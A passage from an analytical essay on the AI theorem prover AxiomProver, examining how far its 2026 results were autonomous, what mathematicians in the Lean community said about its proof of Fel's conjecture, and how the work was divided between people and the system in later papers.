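Anyone can read the input files, compile the output files and compare the two. But Axiom has not published logs of the runs, so outsiders have to take the company's word that nobody intervened and that the system had no material beyond the files listed.

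They also don't know how many runs came before the successful one. If a run failed and people added a definition to the problem text before starting again, they could truthfully say that they gave no hints after kickoff in the second run, even though the first had shown them what the system needed. Repeating a run with the same input is less of a concern, because Lean can identify the successful attempt without a mathematician having to judge it. Still, a system that succeeds once in fifty attempts is less capable than one that succeeds the first time, although both are autonomous within a run.

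There is some indirect evidence that people did not intervene in the main run on regular primes. AxiomProver took a long detour through the von Staudt–Clausen theorem that a number theorist guiding the proof would probably have avoided.

These accounts also have named authors, one of whom, Dawei Chen, works outside the company. He could at least confirm which conjecture he brought and what argument he got back. A complete log would be better evidence, as would a run that outsiders started themselves on a problem they chose.

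### The Lean users' discussion

On 7 February 2026, Nguyễn asked other Lean users whether Axiom's newly solved problem was "really a big deal". The discussion lasted less than a day and was mainly about Fel's conjecture, whose solution Axiom had just announced on social media.

Thomas Browning thought the announcement "slightly overhyped" and pointed out that Fel's paper had few citations. He found it interesting that AI had started to tackle published conjectures, but thought calling this one a big deal was "a bit of a stretch".

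A lack of citations shows that few people had taken an interest in the conjecture, not that it was easy. Timothy Chow warned against judging its difficulty too quickly, arguing that one can't usually tell how hard a problem is until many people have tried it. Some problems look easy but turn out to be hard. Many people fail to solve others before someone finds a short solution, and then people tend to decide that the problem was never difficult. Chow called this the egg of Columbus effect, after the story in which Columbus stands an egg on its end by cracking the shell and onlookers protest that anyone could have done it. He concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to call Fel's conjecture either hard or easy.

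Chow also suggested a possible argument in Axiom's favour, that the proof might have required fluent use of a broader and deeper range of known results than AI systems had needed for Erdős's problems. He likened one style of mathematics to the television character MacGyver, who improvises with whatever is at hand, and another to the Borg of Star Trek, who absorb everything they meet. Axiom's claim seemed to him closer to the Borg. The proof doesn't support this argument very well, since its most specialised ingredient from Mathlib is the file on Bernoulli numbers and the rest is the algebra of power series.

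#### "Theory-building"

The sharpest disagreement was over Axiom's use of the phrase "theory-building" in its announcement. Chow traced the idea to an essay by Timothy Gowers about two cultures in mathematics, people who mainly solve problems and people who mainly build theories. He took Axiom to be contrasting Fel's conjecture with Erdős's problems, which are often seen as pure problem-solving. He objected that a conjecture's subject doesn't determine what kind of work its proof involves. His example of real theory-building was Alexander Grothendieck's invention of schemes, which changed the foundations of algebraic geometry.

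Adam Topaz also rejected the phrase, but he based his verdict on the k-differentials files, which he had read by mistake. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, interpreted the phrase more kindly, suggesting that AxiomProver had solved a problem "so that Fel could build a theory".

About an hour and a half after giving his verdict, Topaz noticed the mistake and opened the correct files. He found the proof of Fel's conjecture "less elementary" because it used Bernoulli numbers. A few minutes later he admitted it was "pretty impressive to have been done by AI".

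His two judgements are therefore about different proofs, and quoting only one would misrepresent his view. He didn't return to the question of theory-building, but his objection also applies to the proof of Fel's conjecture, which combines known tools neatly but introduces no new concept.

#### Buzzard's reply

Before Topaz found his mistake, Buzzard had answered those who might dismiss the result because the solution was short. He argued that, whether or not the problem was easy in retrospect, a machine had solved it "with no human involvement" and people now knew something new, which he thought was interesting in itself. If anyone called the conjecture easy without having read the proof, he would challenge them to prove it without looking.

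Buzzard's point about new knowledge is right for Fel's conjecture, which had no known proof, but not for dead ends, where number theorists had known the essential result since 1947. His phrase "no human involvement" repeats Axiom's claim and is true only of the run, since people had already supplied the formula. The challenge is fair, though. The published proof looks almost inevitable after substituting $e^t$ for $z$, but Fel started from the same identity and did not make that substitution.

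#### Praise from Scott Kominers

Scott Kominers, a professor at Harvard Business School, was more enthusiastic than the Lean users. He told Wired he found the result astounding and praised the elegance of the mathematics as well as the automation. Wired described him as familiar with Axiom's technology.

He also had a small connection to the February papers. Chen and colleagues thank him for comments on an earlier version of the paper on dead ends and cite his proof that similar digit walks are impossible among the Fibonacci and Lucas numbers. He is therefore better informed than most commentators, but less detached than a stranger. If he was admiring the elegance of the printed proof of Fel's conjecture, some of the credit belongs to the people who streamlined it.

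### A more careful definition

Axiom's later papers describe the division of work in more detail. In an appendix to *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models*, from April 2026, Rekha Biswal, Ono and Jujian Zhang write that one of their aims is "to clarify the division of labor". People wrote the mathematical statements, and AxiomProver translated them into Lean and proved them. The three add that they did not use the system to discover the statement of their third theorem.

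They also define "autonomously" to mean that, after receiving the input files, AxiomProver produced the output files "without further mathematical intervention in the proof script". Nobody wrote or repaired the Lean proofs line by line. This claim is narrower than "zero human involvement" and easier to defend, because it allows for routine help such as restarting a crashed program.

AxiomProver formalised one theorem in the first of two runs. People then gave it the resulting file as a starting point for the other two theorems in the second run. Each run was autonomous by the definition, but people had planned the sequence.

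The abstract is worded less carefully. It describes the theorems as "autonomously produced and formalized" by AxiomProver from natural-language statements. Taken literally, producing a theorem would include coming up with its statement, which the appendix credits to the authors. Lau's appendix to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* also uses the word loosely. Lau promises to "make precise what 'produced' means", a phrase that also appears in the February paper on dead ends. But people had already drafted the proof, so "produced" describes a smaller contribution than it did for Fel's conjecture.

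*ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (Angdinata, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies which primes occur, ignoring signs, among the values of Ramanujan's function $\tau(n)$. The abstract says that AxiomProver produced the paper's main engine "from a natural-language statement of the problem". But the list of input files also includes three research papers and a file allowing the system to assume both the $abc$ conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers that satisfy $a + b = c$, and a published result by B. Xiong. By contrast, people withheld the literature from the system during the discovery phase for k-differentials.

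Xiong then improved the paper's bound. The first version showed that at most about $X^{9/10} \log X$ primes up to $X$ can occur. After reading a draft, Xiong pointed out that one of the inequalities held with a smaller exponent, which lowered the bound to about $X^{13/22}$. The Lean proof could confirm that a bound followed from its assumptions, but a specialist was needed to notice that the assumptions could be stronger.

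Two papers from the summer are closer to the February arrangement. In the first, *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions*, Chen, Mogielnicki and Ono (2026) answer a question that other mathematicians had recently published about counting certain rearrangements of the numbers $1, 2, \dots, 2n$. They gave AxiomProver a single file that stated three theorems without proofs. The system had to find the proofs, but the file already contained the counting formula, as was the case for Fel's conjecture.

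The second is *On a conjecture of Han and Xiong for fractional Gaussian binomial coefficients* (August 2026), for which AxiomProver also worked from a text without proofs. The appendix lists the three results the system formalised and a fourth it did not. It also says that the human author checked the formal statements against the theorems in the paper, a step the February papers don't mention.

### Smaller and larger roles by November

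By autumn, AxiomProver's most common task was formalising proofs that Axiom credited to people. It formalised 21 statements for *Local Factors in the BSD Conjecture*, whose authors take responsibility for the mathematics and for the match between the paper and the Lean files. In its list of publications, Axiom describes the work on nine papers from September and October 2026. For seven, it credits the proof to its mathematicians or to the company as a whole, and mentions AxiomProver only for formalising and verifying the results. The descriptions are short, so they may leave out other help from AI.

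The other two descriptions give AI a larger part. Axiom says the classification of polynomials in three variables took "weeks of human–AI collaboration". Credit for the work on the Collatz conjecture is hard to divide, because Axiom first writes that Kenny Lau "has sharpened" Mazur's theorem and then that AxiomProver "autonomously developed the refinement". Both can be true if Lau set the task and wrote the paper while the system found the improvement, but someone who read only the first statement would credit Lau with the mathematics.

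The widest range of roles appears in *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (Granville, 2026), a November paper by a mathematician outside the company. Granville did the main work himself. He studies how large the degrees of several polynomials that add up to zero can be, compared with the number of their roots. In an appendix, Ono and Zhang describe three tasks they gave AxiomProver, with no hints beyond the input files.

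The first task was to formalise a proof that Granville had already written. In the second, they asked the system to sharpen some of his inequalities if it could, without telling it what the better version would be. Take four polynomials of the same degree $D$ that add up to zero, have no root common to all four, and satisfy no other linear relation. Let $N_1$ be the number of points where exactly one of them is zero, and $N_2$ the number where exactly two are. A simple bound is

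$$D \le 2N_1 + 3N_2 - 6.$$

AxiomProver found that one can subtract a further 1 from the right-hand side for each point where a single polynomial has a simple root, and for each point where two polynomials vanish to the same order. Ono and Zhang say that a mathematician could have found this by going through the cases. Granville has since proved a general inequality for any number of polynomials, which includes AxiomProver's result as the case of four polynomials. His introduction also gives an outside mathematician's account of what AxiomProver contributed, although Axiom's researchers ran the system.

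The third task left even more open. The system received a draft of the paper, in which Granville invited readers to investigate the equation

$$r^2x^8 + s^2y^8 + u^2z^8 + v^2w^8 = 0,$$

where all eight letters stand for polynomials and $r$, $s$, $u$ and $v$ have degree 1. Nobody supplied a theorem to prove. AxiomProver came up with one about the Wronskian of three of the terms, a determinant made from the terms and their first and second derivatives. Under conditions that include $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ having the same degree, the Wronskian is a constant times $(xyzw)^6$.

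So the system did choose a statement for itself, within a question that Granville had posed. The statement has a short proof:

- Differentiating $r^2x^8$ twice still leaves a factor $x^6$, so $x^6$ divides the Wronskian. The same is true of $y^6$ and $z^6$.
- The fourth term is minus the sum of the other three, so one can swap it in, and $w^6$ divides the Wronskian too.
- The conditions rule out common factors, so the whole product $(xyzw)^6$ divides the Wronskian. If $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ have degree $e$, this product has degree $24e$.
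- Each term has degree at most $8e + 2$, which limits the degree of the Wronskian to $3(8e + 2) - 6 = 24e$. There is no room for any other factor except a constant.

This argument doesn't use the theorem's condition that the sharpened inequality is an equality. The theorem also leaves Granville's main question open, because it describes what a solution would have to look like without showing whether one exists.
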